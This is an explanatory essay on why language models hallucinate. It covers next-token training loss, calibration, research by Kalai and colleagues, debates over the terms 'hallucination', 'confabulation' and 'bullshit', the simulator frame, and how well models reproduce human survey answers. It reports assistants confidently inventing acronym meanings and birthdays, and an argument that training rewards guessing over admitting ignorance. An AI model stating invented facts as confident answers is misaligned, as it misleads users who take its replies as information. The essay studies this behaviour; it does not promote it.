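# Accuracy and Hallucination in Language Models Trained to Predict Text

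## What a language model is trained to do, and what counts as an error

A large language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes the probability of each possible continuation. Other software then picks a continuation and prints it. Companies have built conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek on these models, and people use them to translate, write code, draft legal briefs and answer questions. Some of the answers are false but fluent, specific and free of any sign of doubt. Such answers are commonly called hallucinations.

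The first and largest part of a language model's training rewards probable text, and a false sentence can be very probable. A model can therefore hallucinate while doing what this training rewards. We have to specify what the model was supposed to match before we can say what went wrong.

### One prompt, from raw text to assistant

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, though people often say "next word" instead of the more exact "next token". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", which names the paper's first author. From this prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, rather than a date. The probabilities add up to 1. Most of the total goes to the names of the months, a little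 goes to "a", as in "born on a farm", and almost none goes to "sandwich".

Sampling turns the list into text. Software draws one token at random, favouring the probable ones, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Suppose the draw is "September". The model now computes probabilities for whatever follows "born on September", mostly the numbers from 1 to 30, and the software draws again. The probability of a whole date is the product of the steps. For a model that has no information about this man and spreads its probability evenly over the year, it comes to

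$$P(\text{September 10}) = P(\text{September}) \times P(\text{10} \mid \text{September}) = \frac{30}{365} \times \frac{1}{30} = \frac{1}{365}.$$

The model learns these probabilities during pretraining. Developers run it over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers to give more probability to the token that came next. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes the training material as only positive examples of fluent language, with no examples of invalid statements to learn from. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If someone types in a quiz question, the model may continue with an answer or with the next question of the quiz.

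Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards. The assistant still produces its replies token by token, but its probabilities no longer simply follow those of ordinary text. For example, "I don't know his birthday" can become a likely reply where the base model would have given a date.

It doesn't always become likely enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the work by Kalai and his co-authors, describes a trial with DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. The model was asked to give Kalai's birthday, in day-month form, only "if you know". It gave three wrong dates in three attempts.

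### Two things a model can match

Behavioural fidelity is how closely a model's outputs match some target across many kinds of task, and the term means little unless the target is specified. That target may be what people would write or do in the same position, or it may be the correct answer.

In most of what a model writes, imitating people well and being correct produce the same text. The correct spelling is also the usual one, and texts that mention the capital of France overwhelmingly give Paris. The two goals differ when a mistake is so common that a good imitation of people repeats it. They also differ on a long multiplication, where an immediate correct answer is quite unlike what a person would manage unaided. They differ on the birthday because the training text may not contain the date at all, a cause unrelated to human error.

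Kalai and colleagues use the birthday example to contrast an autocomplete system with a reliable assistant. They argue that autocomplete trained on ideal data should spell correctly but may still fabricate the date. This is a minor problem in autocomplete, because a date is the right kind of text to come next and the person typing knows the real one and can correct it. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date doesn't know it, and so takes the answer as information.

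Kalai and Vempala (2024) also argue, in the earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that the same probabilities that work well for predicting text work badly for stating facts. They imagine a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if a model makes up such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because for every real lunch there are a great many imaginary ones.

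Kalai and Vempala note in passing that a base model is unlikely to back out of a statement with a continuation like "actually never mind, I have no idea", because the training text does not contain such retractions. This seems to be an underrated part of the difficulty. After the words "was born on", the continuation that best fits the training text is a date. If the model doesn't know the date, the only safe and honest continuation is to admit that, which people hardly ever do at that point in a sentence.

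### Right, wrong, silent, and how sure

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. An abstention is a reply that makes no claim, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. A reply to a question with a single right answer can therefore be correct, wrong, or an abstention, and accuracy counts only the correct replies.

OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI treats the share of wrong answers as the hallucination rate, which is reasonable as long as readers remember that it is a share of all questions. Of the questions gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted, it got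 54% wrong. Both figures describe the results fairly, and a "hallucination rate" reported without its denominator could refer to either.

Calibration concerns probabilities rather than answers. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she announces a 70% chance of rain, on about 30% of the days when she announces 30%, and so on. Kalai and Vempala take this example from a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid and call calibration a minimal requirement. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning meets it, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

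Similarly, the evenly spread birthday model assigns 1/365 to each date, which accurately reflects a lack of information and will prove right on average over many strangers. But a date drawn from it is false 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly but is perfectly calibrated because it attaches a confidence of 0% to each answer. Good calibration therefore does not prevent false statements, though it can provide the information that a system or reader would need to hold them back.

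### What the word hallucination covers

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Because the statements must be plausible, the definition excludes gibberish and answers too absurd for anyone to believe. The term is otherwise loosely defined, and Kalai and Vempala say that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a hallucination.

Hallucinations are most usefully divided by what the statement conflicts with. In work on summarisation and translation, researchers give the model a document and compare the output with it. A claim that the document does not support is a closed-domain hallucination, whether or not the model was told to use only that document. When there is no document, researchers compare the output with the world, and a false claim is usually called an open-domain hallucination. Kalai and Vempala instead define the open-domain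 kind as output without grounding in the training data, which is equivalent only if the training data are true. They see no statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, since anyone with the source can check the output against it and discard what does not match. They read OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as consistent with this, because post-training reduced closed-domain hallucinations more than open-domain ones.

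Unfaithfulness to a source and falsehood are separate faults, and either can occur without the other. If a summary of a company report adds the correct name of the chief executive, which the report omits, the addition is true but unfaithful. An assistant that searches the web can make the opposite error by faithfully repeating a false claim. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) discussed an example in which the wrong answers "correctly summarized online content that contained misinformation", and for that reason he did not count them as hallucinations. He is right by the standard of faithfulness, but a user who wanted to know whether the claim was true was still misinformed.

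Usage also varies on whether mistakes that a rule could have prevented count as hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala doubt that a slip on something like 572 < 120523 does, since researchers often classify such slips as arithmetic or reasoning errors. Two years later, Kalai and colleagues wrote of a "letter-counting hallucination" when a model miscounts the letters in a word. Kalai and Vempala are among the authors of both papers, so the difference reflects how loosely the word is used more than a dispute between researchers. The 2026 paper avoids the problem in its mathematics by dividing all plausible responses into valid ones and errors, counting "I don't know" as valid. It does not settle the hard cases.

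A definition of "hallucination" that covers both main uses would be "a plausible, confidently stated falsehood, or a claim that the given source does not support."

### "What does PGGB stand for?"

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants this question. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered that the letters can stand for different things but that one of the most common meanings is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues mark all three as wrong. The paper's opening diagram includes a real expansion, the Production Guild of Great Britain.

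All three replies are wrong, and none is an abstention. As text they are mostly competent. Each reads like a helpful answer about an acronym, and two of the three invented names have the right initials. Claude's has an H that is not in the question and lacks a B, so it conflicts with the prompt as well as with the facts. Comparing initials would be enough to reject Claude's answer, but catching "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" takes outside knowledge.

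ChatGPT's reply also includes the phrase "can stand for different things", which looks like a hedge but only means that the acronym is ambiguous, as acronyms generally are. It doesn't indicate that this particular expansion might be invented, and the phrase "most common" suggests that it is real.

These three replies only illustrate the errors and don't measure how often they occur. The paper's sentence on whether the assistants searched the web is garbled, so it is unclear whether a search could have prevented the errors.

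### Is it an error at all?

Some people in the field think the word "error" doesn't apply to a language model itself. Andrej Karpathy, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a December 2023 post, reproduced by Willison, that "hallucination is all LLMs do" (LLMs are large language models). He describes these models as dream machines. A prompt starts the dream, a hazy recollection of the training documents steers it, and most of the time the result is useful. When it isn't, people call it a hallucination, but in his view the model is only "doing what it always does". The Bullshit Machines' *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, an online lesson for general readers, similarly describes the output as a guess at the words that would have followed the question if the question had been in the training text.

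Karpathy is right that a language model has no separate procedure for producing falsehoods. It computes probabilities and draws a token in the same way for "Paris" and for an invented birthday. The two cases can still differ in detectable ways. Kalai and Vempala cite several groups who identified hallucinations from the model alone, using its internal activity, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. Being trained to predict text also doesn't excuse every error, since an expansion of the abbreviation PGGB with no word for the B is poor text as well as poor information.

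Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a muddled version of the same idea to Fortune (2023). She said that models are "designed to predict the next word" and that there will be some rate at which a model "does that inaccurately". Some hallucinations may well be failures of prediction, but the guessed birthday isn't one, because an excellent predictor would also put a date there.

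Other critics accept that something is wrong but object to calling it "hallucination". Kalai and his co-authors themselves concede in their preprint that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". A language model answering a question has no percept to get wrong. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues for "confabulation" instead, citing the clinical literature, in which a confabulating patient gives false information without intending to lie or knowing that it is false. Two memory researchers called this "honest lying". The term conveys that the model fills a gap with something plausible and does not intend to deceive. But it also implies that the speaker sincerely believes what he says, and whether a language model has beliefs is a much harder question than whether its answer was false.

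The other candidate is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Philosophers who apply the term to ChatGPT need only a weak version, in which the speaker lacks any concern for truth but need not intend to mislead anyone. They argue that if the program has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, its design directs them at producing convincing text. They don't apply the term to a rock, which also has no concern for truth, because a rock does not produce sentences that look like assertions. The strength of this view is that it also covers true answers. A correct reply deserves less trust than its correctness suggests if the system would have produced a false one just as readily.

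The argument fits a base model better than a finished assistant. Post-training often does reward correct answers, and in the SimpleQA results above one assistant declined to answer half the questions, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to the truth. Scott Alexander's phrase "shameless guesses" may describe an assistant better. As *Worth Reading* (2026) summarises his argument, training rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones, so a model scores better by guessing. Such guesses are not quite bullshit, though the summary equates the two, because a student who guesses in an exam wants to be right. The summary's complaint about responsibility holds whether the errors are called guesses or bullshit, because "hallucination" sounds like something that happens to a system and draws attention away from the company that trained and sold it.

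A third position, which Karpathy also supports, judges the output by how people use it. According to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*, he regards hallucination as a real problem for assistants, which are more than the underlying model, and he listed ways to reduce it, such as retrieving documents to anchor the answer. His two claims are compatible because one is about a base model that completes text and the other is about a product that answers questions. Kalai and colleagues likewise compare the three PGGB replies with what a reliable human assistant would do, which is to admit ignorance or ask for context.

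For a deployed assistant, this is the standard that matters most. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for filing research that contained invented cases, and it would not have helped them that the citations were probable text. How bad an invented detail is under this standard depends on the situation. A novelist may want an invented birthday for a character. Kalai and colleagues observe that even among factual answers, making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of an elevator.

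## How predicting the next word produces many behaviours

A company can sell a text predictor as an assistant only because pretraining teaches it to do far more than finish sentences. Developers train the base model by minimising one quantity, not by setting it separate exercises in translation or programming. That quantity determines which continuations the model learns to produce, including false ones, and how often it produces them.

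### The quantity that pretraining minimises

The birthday calculation multiplied the probability of a month by the probability of a day. The same multiplication works for a text of any length. If the tokens are $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The probability of a document is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A program that assigns the right probability to every next token therefore also assigns the right probability to every whole document, whether a recipe or a proof.

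Training compares the model's probabilities, written $q$, with text that people actually wrote. The cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to each token that came next:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is zero for a token to which the model gave probability 1 and 0.69 for a token at probability 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. These values use natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

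Now fix one context, and let $p(x)$ be the true share of texts in which token $x$ follows it. The expected cost splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence of model from text}}.$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, because $\log z\le z-1$ gives $\sum p\log(q/p)\le\sum p\,(q/p-1)\le 0$. Equality holds only if $q=p$ for every token, so only the true conditional probabilities minimise the loss.

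Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that nobody can in general measure the divergence, because that would require knowing the true probabilities. Developers see only the sum. They can tell from a falling loss that the model is getting closer to the text, but not how far away it still is.

### Canberra or Sydney

Suppose that 80% of the texts that complete a sentence about Australia's capital give "Canberra" and 20% give "Sydney". The costs of some possible predictions, in nats, are:

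| Prediction (Canberra/Sydney) | Cost if the text has Canberra | Cost if the text has Sydney | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80/20 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 99/1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 99% and Sydney 1% has a higher loss than one that gives each 50%. Its loss is a little lower on the texts that are right but much higher on those that say Sydney. If it gave Sydney no probability, a single text that said Sydney would make the loss infinite. The loss therefore rewards a model for reproducing both the truth and the error in the proportions in which people write them.

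Gradient descent, the simplest training method, leads to the same result. Each token has an internal score that determines its probability, and *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) describes how training changes that score. If the model currently gives Sydney probability $p$, a text with Sydney raises Sydney's score in proportion to $1-p$, and a text with Canberra lowers it in proportion to $p$. With Sydney in 20% of the texts and Canberra in 80%, the increases and decreases balance when $0.2(1-p)=0.8p$, which gives $p=0.2$.

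Real training can miss this point, and it does so first for rare tokens. Adaptive optimisers scale down each update according to a running estimate of the size of recent ones. When a rare token appears, this estimate rises and shrinks the update that should raise the token's score. The estimate then decays during the long gap before the token's next appearance, so the updates that lower its score are shrunk less. The token's probability therefore settles below its true frequency, and slowing training down does not remove the bias. The paper tests this in a simple word-frequency model and a small language model.

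If the software always picks the most probable token, it answers Canberra every time and the user never sees the error. Sampling from the model's probabilities instead produces Sydney one time in five.

The 80/20 split is also only an average, and a model can beat it by using the words that came before. Suppose half the texts are reference works, 98% of which have Canberra, and half are casual posts, 62% of which do, so the overall share is still 80%. A model that can tell the two apart will predict 98/2 in the reference works and 62/38 in the posts, which lowers its average loss from 0.50 to 0.38 nats. Training therefore rewards picking up clues about who is writing, and it rewards accuracy to the extent that those clues point to an accurate writer.

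### Many tasks in one body of text

The same argument applies to every regularity in the training text. Some pages contain an English sentence followed by its French translation. Others contain a theorem and its proof, a description of a function and then the code, or a question and a reply. In each case, the model has to fit the conditional distribution of the second part given the first, and its loss is higher if it lacks the relevant skill. After "37 × 24 =" nearly every text has 888, so the entropy is close to zero and a model that can multiply can avoid almost all of the loss.

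Models also learn grammar by predicting the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a standard test in which a model receives "The keys to the cabinet" and researchers compare its probabilities for "are" and "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer "is". Modern models do well on a wide range of such tests. Millière and Buckner also cite an experiment in which models were trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb. The models still got the agreement right when many words separated the two, which is hard to explain by memorised word sequences.

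In *Talking about Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan counts it among the field's surprises that a good enough model can do so much of the work for which people need intelligence by predicting the next token. The mathematics above shows that a perfect predictor of text would have whatever skills the text displays, but not that a finite network will learn them. Even a perfect predictor of human writing would write bad proofs where the context suggested a bad mathematician.

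A system trained to predict tokens may do other things too, including reason. Some people infer from the training alone that it can't, a mistake Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The inference leaves out post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A network that multiplies and a network that has memorised a multiplication table get the same loss on the table, so we can't tell from the objective alone which one we have. Some readers have seen the fallacy in a sentence in Shanahan's article, which says roughly that a bare model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences. In a later note, Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading and wrote that his concern was the misuse of words.

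Rejecting the fallacy doesn't establish that a model has a given skill. Millière and Buckner take seriously the worry that models succeed mostly on cases similar to their training examples, since small changes in how a task is phrased can make performance collapse. Experiments on the trained model are needed to tell whether it has a skill or a shallow substitute.

The single training objective also has no separate term for factual truth. Shanahan compares a prompt about the first person to walk on the Moon with one about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. "Neil Armstrong" is true of the world and "the Shire" is true only in Tolkien's novels, but for the bare model both are likely continuations.

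### Choosing a task with a prompt

If a task is a conditional distribution, a user can choose the task by choosing the context. For example, in 2019, researchers could get OpenAI's GPT-2 to roughly summarize an article by adding "TL;DR:" at the end, because a summary tends to follow those letters on the internet. Its much larger 2020 successor, GPT-3, could attempt many tasks when given an instruction and a few worked examples in the prompt. Neither technique changed the model's internal numbers.

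Conversation needs the same kind of arrangement. Shanahan observes that a question followed immediately by its answer, with no sign of who is speaking, may not be very likely text, whereas a play script with named speakers taking turns is more familiar. Developers could put a hidden passage before the user's words that introduced a dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable assistant and included a few correct exchanges about sums and Einstein's birthplace. After this passage, a correct answer was the natural continuation of the question about Rwanda's southern neighbour. Models now learn much of this question-answering behaviour in post-training.

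A prompt can only select a task that the model learned during training to associate with the description it gives. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) illustrates this with the logical operations XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and XNOR, which is true when the inputs agree. Each is the negation of the other, so they are about equally hard, but "XOR" appears roughly 15 times as often in print. Adding the name "XOR" to a prompt with worked examples improved accuracy substantially, but neither adding "XNOR" nor describing the operation helped. Two operations are too few to establish a general rule, but we would expect this result if models learn how to use names from the text around them.

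### When lower loss brings better performance

Developers track the loss on held-out text, called the validation loss, because it is steady and takes little compute to measure. They care about it mainly as a sign of how well the finished model will do its tasks, which it predicts fairly well on average for models that share their training data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) on eight standard tests. The lowest validation loss and the best test results came at similar batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments). Scores on individual tests fluctuated much more.

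Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, likewise report that reductions in loss led to better test results, whether the extra training used repeated or paraphrased text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the link between loss and accuracy is loose at 150 million parameters. Every modified training run with lower loss than the baseline also beat its average accuracy of 41.0%, but the most accurate run, at 43.3%, had only the third-lowest loss. All these models are much smaller than commercial ones, and much of the mismatch between loss and accuracy may be noise that shrinks as models grow.

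The condition about shared training data comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which plotted loss on general text against loss on test questions for more than 6,000 saved models. The points stayed on nearly the same curve when the model's size, training settings or architecture changed, but the curve moved when the training data changed. Two models with equal loss on general text can therefore differ a good deal on tasks if one learned from encyclopaedic text and the other from something else.

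Their test loss measures how little probability a model gives the correct answer to a question, and it can fall steadily while accuracy stays the same. On a set of hard school science questions, one of their models never did better than chance, although its test loss followed the expected curve. A multiple-choice score improves only when the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong ones, so it doesn't change if all the answers become more probable together.

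This helps to explain why Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss in only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse. They also found that the choice of validation text could reverse a comparison between models trained on different data. On a test of questions about a passage, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured it on computer code.

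A year later two of the same researchers were more hopeful. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. They could not see the regular relation between model size and loss when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but it was precise when they tried 256. They say that predictions about tasks inherit these tuning problems and add to them, so some of the irregularity in the 46 tasks may come from badly tuned models. But they adopt the principle from Mayilvahanan's group that equal loss on equal data means equal capability, and do not test it themselves.

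A model with lower loss can also be less accurate, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy, as the Canberra table shows. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and always 99% confident. Its loss, calculated as before, is 0.93 nats. A second model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a loss of 0.61 nats. Someone choosing by loss would pick the second model, which is less accurate. That might be the better choice for someone who relies on the stated confidence, but not for someone who sees only the answers.

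The link between better prediction and better performance weakens further once developers train the model again for a particular purpose. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared base models before and after further training on step-by-step reasoning. Better prediction tended to go with better reasoning, but in three of five groups, some models with lower pretraining loss did worse after the further training. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) similarly reports that a model with 64 wide layers had clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers but did slightly worse on tasks.

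Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, examined how the loss is spread over individual tokens. They trained a small model repeatedly on 120 invented facts and tested it on new phrasings of the questions. Between the fifth and twelfth pass through the data, the average loss on the correct answers rose by 60%, while the failure rate rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. A few correct answers had become very improbable and pulled up the average, but the typical one was still nearly certain, so the median loss stayed near zero. Among story-writing models that they trained from scratch, however, lower average loss almost always went with higher quality, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between the loss and an AI judge's scores. The average seems to be reliable when all tokens improve together, but misleading when training helps some at the expense of others.

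Chen and colleagues propose that "coverage" matters instead. Suppose a developer draws $N$ answers from the model and keeps the best one, as some systems do. This can work even if good answers aren't the model's most likely ones, as long as the model doesn't make them more than about $N$ times rarer than they are in the training data. Coverage is the extent to which this condition holds. Their simplest example is a biased coin. If heads comes up once in 1,000 tosses and the training data happen to contain no heads, the best fit gives heads probability zero. The divergence is then infinite, although the model is nearly right about 999 tosses in 1,000. They prove that if the training data already contain good answers at a reasonable rate, next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy. In their experiment on a graph puzzle, though, coverage sometimes got worse while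 the divergence was still falling.

Text can have low perplexity and still be false. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared models given ordinary further training with models whose further training added noise to protect the privacy of the data. The private models often wrote text of lower perplexity about scientific topics, but the ordinary models got more of their facts right. Perplexity was measured on the models' own output rather than on held-out human text, so the result is about fluency, but it is still a reason not to assume that predictable text is reliable.

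### Rare behaviours count for little

The loss is an average over tokens, so each behaviour counts in proportion to the amount of text it governs. If behaviour $b$ governs a share $w_b$ of the tokens and the average loss on those tokens is $L_b$, then $L=\sum_b w_b L_b$. If statements of drug doses make up one token in 100,000, cutting the average loss on them from 4 nats to 2 is a large improvement in predicting doses, but it lowers $L$ by only 0.00002 nats. A much smaller improvement in predicting commas could lower $L$ more, because commas are far more common.

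*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that the 2,500 most frequent tokens in a collection of web pages accounted for about 75% of the total loss. Enlarging the vocabulary from about 24,000 to 196,000 tokens lowered the overall loss from 3.37 to 3.12 nats but raised the loss on infrequent tokens, which the overall figure alone would not show.

The weights also affect the order of learning. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn frequent tokens early and rare ones substantially later. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the pretraining of nine models. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations, then picking facts out of a passage. They learned simple world knowledge after logic, and multi-step arithmetic late.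 The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but only when success was defined as reaching a fixed accuracy. Models usually learned tasks that combine several skills after the component skills, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. One hypothesis the researchers discuss is that the loss declines smoothly because it sums the effects of many separate skills, which models learn roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss.

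A model can also lose rare abilities without its average prediction error revealing which ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) studied small models after developers had compressed their internal numbers to save memory. Some could still write rare words but no longer define them. Across nine heavily compressed models, perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, rose in step with the loss of definitions (rank correlation 0.96). Perplexity therefore reflected the damage, but it could not be used to tell that rare words in particular were affected, or at what point a model lost their meanings.

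Averaging can also hide a single decisive error. Veličković and colleagues study models that copy strings of zeros and ones, using a common class of networks that always pick the most probable token. They prove that if such a model copies one endless pattern with near certainty, it gets some other long strings wrong while its average prediction error stays near zero. For example, if it copies a long row of zeros ending in a one as all zeros, the copy is wrong, but only one digit is at fault, and that digit's share of the average shrinks as the string grows. Their tests on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, followed the predicted trend with some noise.

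Finally, the weighting affects tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted from the training objective alone that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. Decoding a cipher is a fair test of this because each coded message has one correct solution, however odd it sounds. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The direction of the error is more instructive, because when the decoding is uncertain, a model will lean towards what people usually write.

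### Is the model a simulator?

Since the loss rewards working out who is writing, one could say that the model imitates that writer. The pseudonymous author Janus developed this idea in *Simulators*, an essay of September 2022. Scott Alexander's post *janus simulators* contrasts it with earlier theorists' ideas of advanced AI as an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that models like GPT are instead simulators, which can produce the words of any of these characters, or of a liar or a fool, depending on the text so far.

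The view explains a good deal. It accounts for the casual writer who says Sydney and the reference work that says Canberra, and for why a hidden introduction describing a knowledgeable assistant improves the answers. It needs one correction, which *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* makes: a base model doesn't simulate one character speaking. It predicts what comes next, and this involves a whole range of characters who might be speaking. In symbols, with $w$ standing for the possible writers,

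$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=\sum_w P(w\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{next}\mid w,\text{text}).$$

In the Canberra example, a context with no clues gives each kind of writer a weight of one half. The predicted probability of "Canberra" is therefore a mixture, $0.5\times0.98+0.5\times0.62=0.80$, which matches neither kind of writer. According to the essay, most texts leave their origin very unclear, which seems to allow for such mixtures.

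*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes asking ChatGPT to review films that do not exist, in the voices of fictional characters known for their honesty. ChatGPT wrote the reviews, although if it were simulating those characters, one would expect them to admit that they had never heard of the films. The post's explanation is that people online rarely reply to questions about films they haven't seen, and hardly ever ask about films that don't exist, so a review is the likely text to follow a request for one.

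A defender of the simulator view can answer that the model is simulating an honest character in a world where the film is real. In terms of the formula this is correct, because in ordinary text a request for a review is strong evidence that the film exists. But to reach this explanation we first have to ask what usually follows such a request, which is already enough to predict the review, whereas the simulator view on its own suggested the wrong answer. ChatGPT had also been through post-training, so its reviews are not a clean test of a base model, though the same pressure towards a review would exist in both.

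*‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* doubts, for similar reasons, that the simulator view adds much to saying that the model predicts the next token of its training data. A commenter on that post replied that the view conveys something extra about the prediction task and displaces more confused ideas. Each seems right about a different use of the view. Asking who would write a text is a quick and often reliable way to guess the style and opinions of an answer. But the honesty of that character is a poor guide to whether the answer will admit ignorance, because that depends on how often people write such admissions at that point in a text.

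## How closely language models reproduce human behaviour

If pretraining rewards a model for working out who is writing, then a model given a description of some people should be able to answer questions and make choices roughly as they would. Many social scientists already use models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents and experimental participants. Other researchers have compared the models with real people. In these comparisons, a model does well when it matches what people do, including their mistakes.

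### Comparing two sets of answers

People in a group rarely all give the same answer, so a fair test compares the whole spread of their answers with the model's. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of surveys, economic choices, moral dilemmas and psychological questionnaires, whose participants came from more than 130 countries. Each prompt describes a group and asks a multiple-choice question, and the researchers obtain a probability from the model for each option.

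The score is based on the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. With $P$ for the people's answers, $Q$ for the model's and $U$ for an even spread over the options,

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even spread scores 0. One example question describes a train that will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill two. If 80% of participants would flip the switch and the model predicts 95%, the model is off by 15 percentage points and a 50/50 guess is off by 30, so the model scores 50.

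This formula can't be used when people split evenly, because the denominator is zero. Hu and his co-authors therefore divide by the distance between people's answers and an even spread, averaged over the whole dataset. If that average were 0.25, the model's prediction for the train would score 40. On another question in the same dataset, where people split 50/50, a prediction of 95/5 would score −80. A model loses many points for being confident on questions that divide people.

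### Opinions, gambles and disagreement

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. A score of 40.80 means that the model's average distance from the human answers was about 60% of the distance for an even spread. Hu and colleagues also describe its predictions as closer to an even spread than to the human answers, but this doesn't follow, because the score doesn't measure the distance between the model's predictions and an even spread. Within each family, larger models scored higher, but giving models more time to reason before answering made almost no difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so larger models may do better today.

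The models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes, and worse on choices, such as which of two gambles to take or whom a self-driving car should spare. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, and on ratings of jokes, even the best models often did worse than a guess that every answer was equally likely. Hu and his co-authors take the difference as evidence of a "value-action gap" in language models, a mismatch between the values a model states and the actions it picks. A simpler explanation may be that people write a great deal about their opinions, while few texts record how a crowd chose between two particular gambles.

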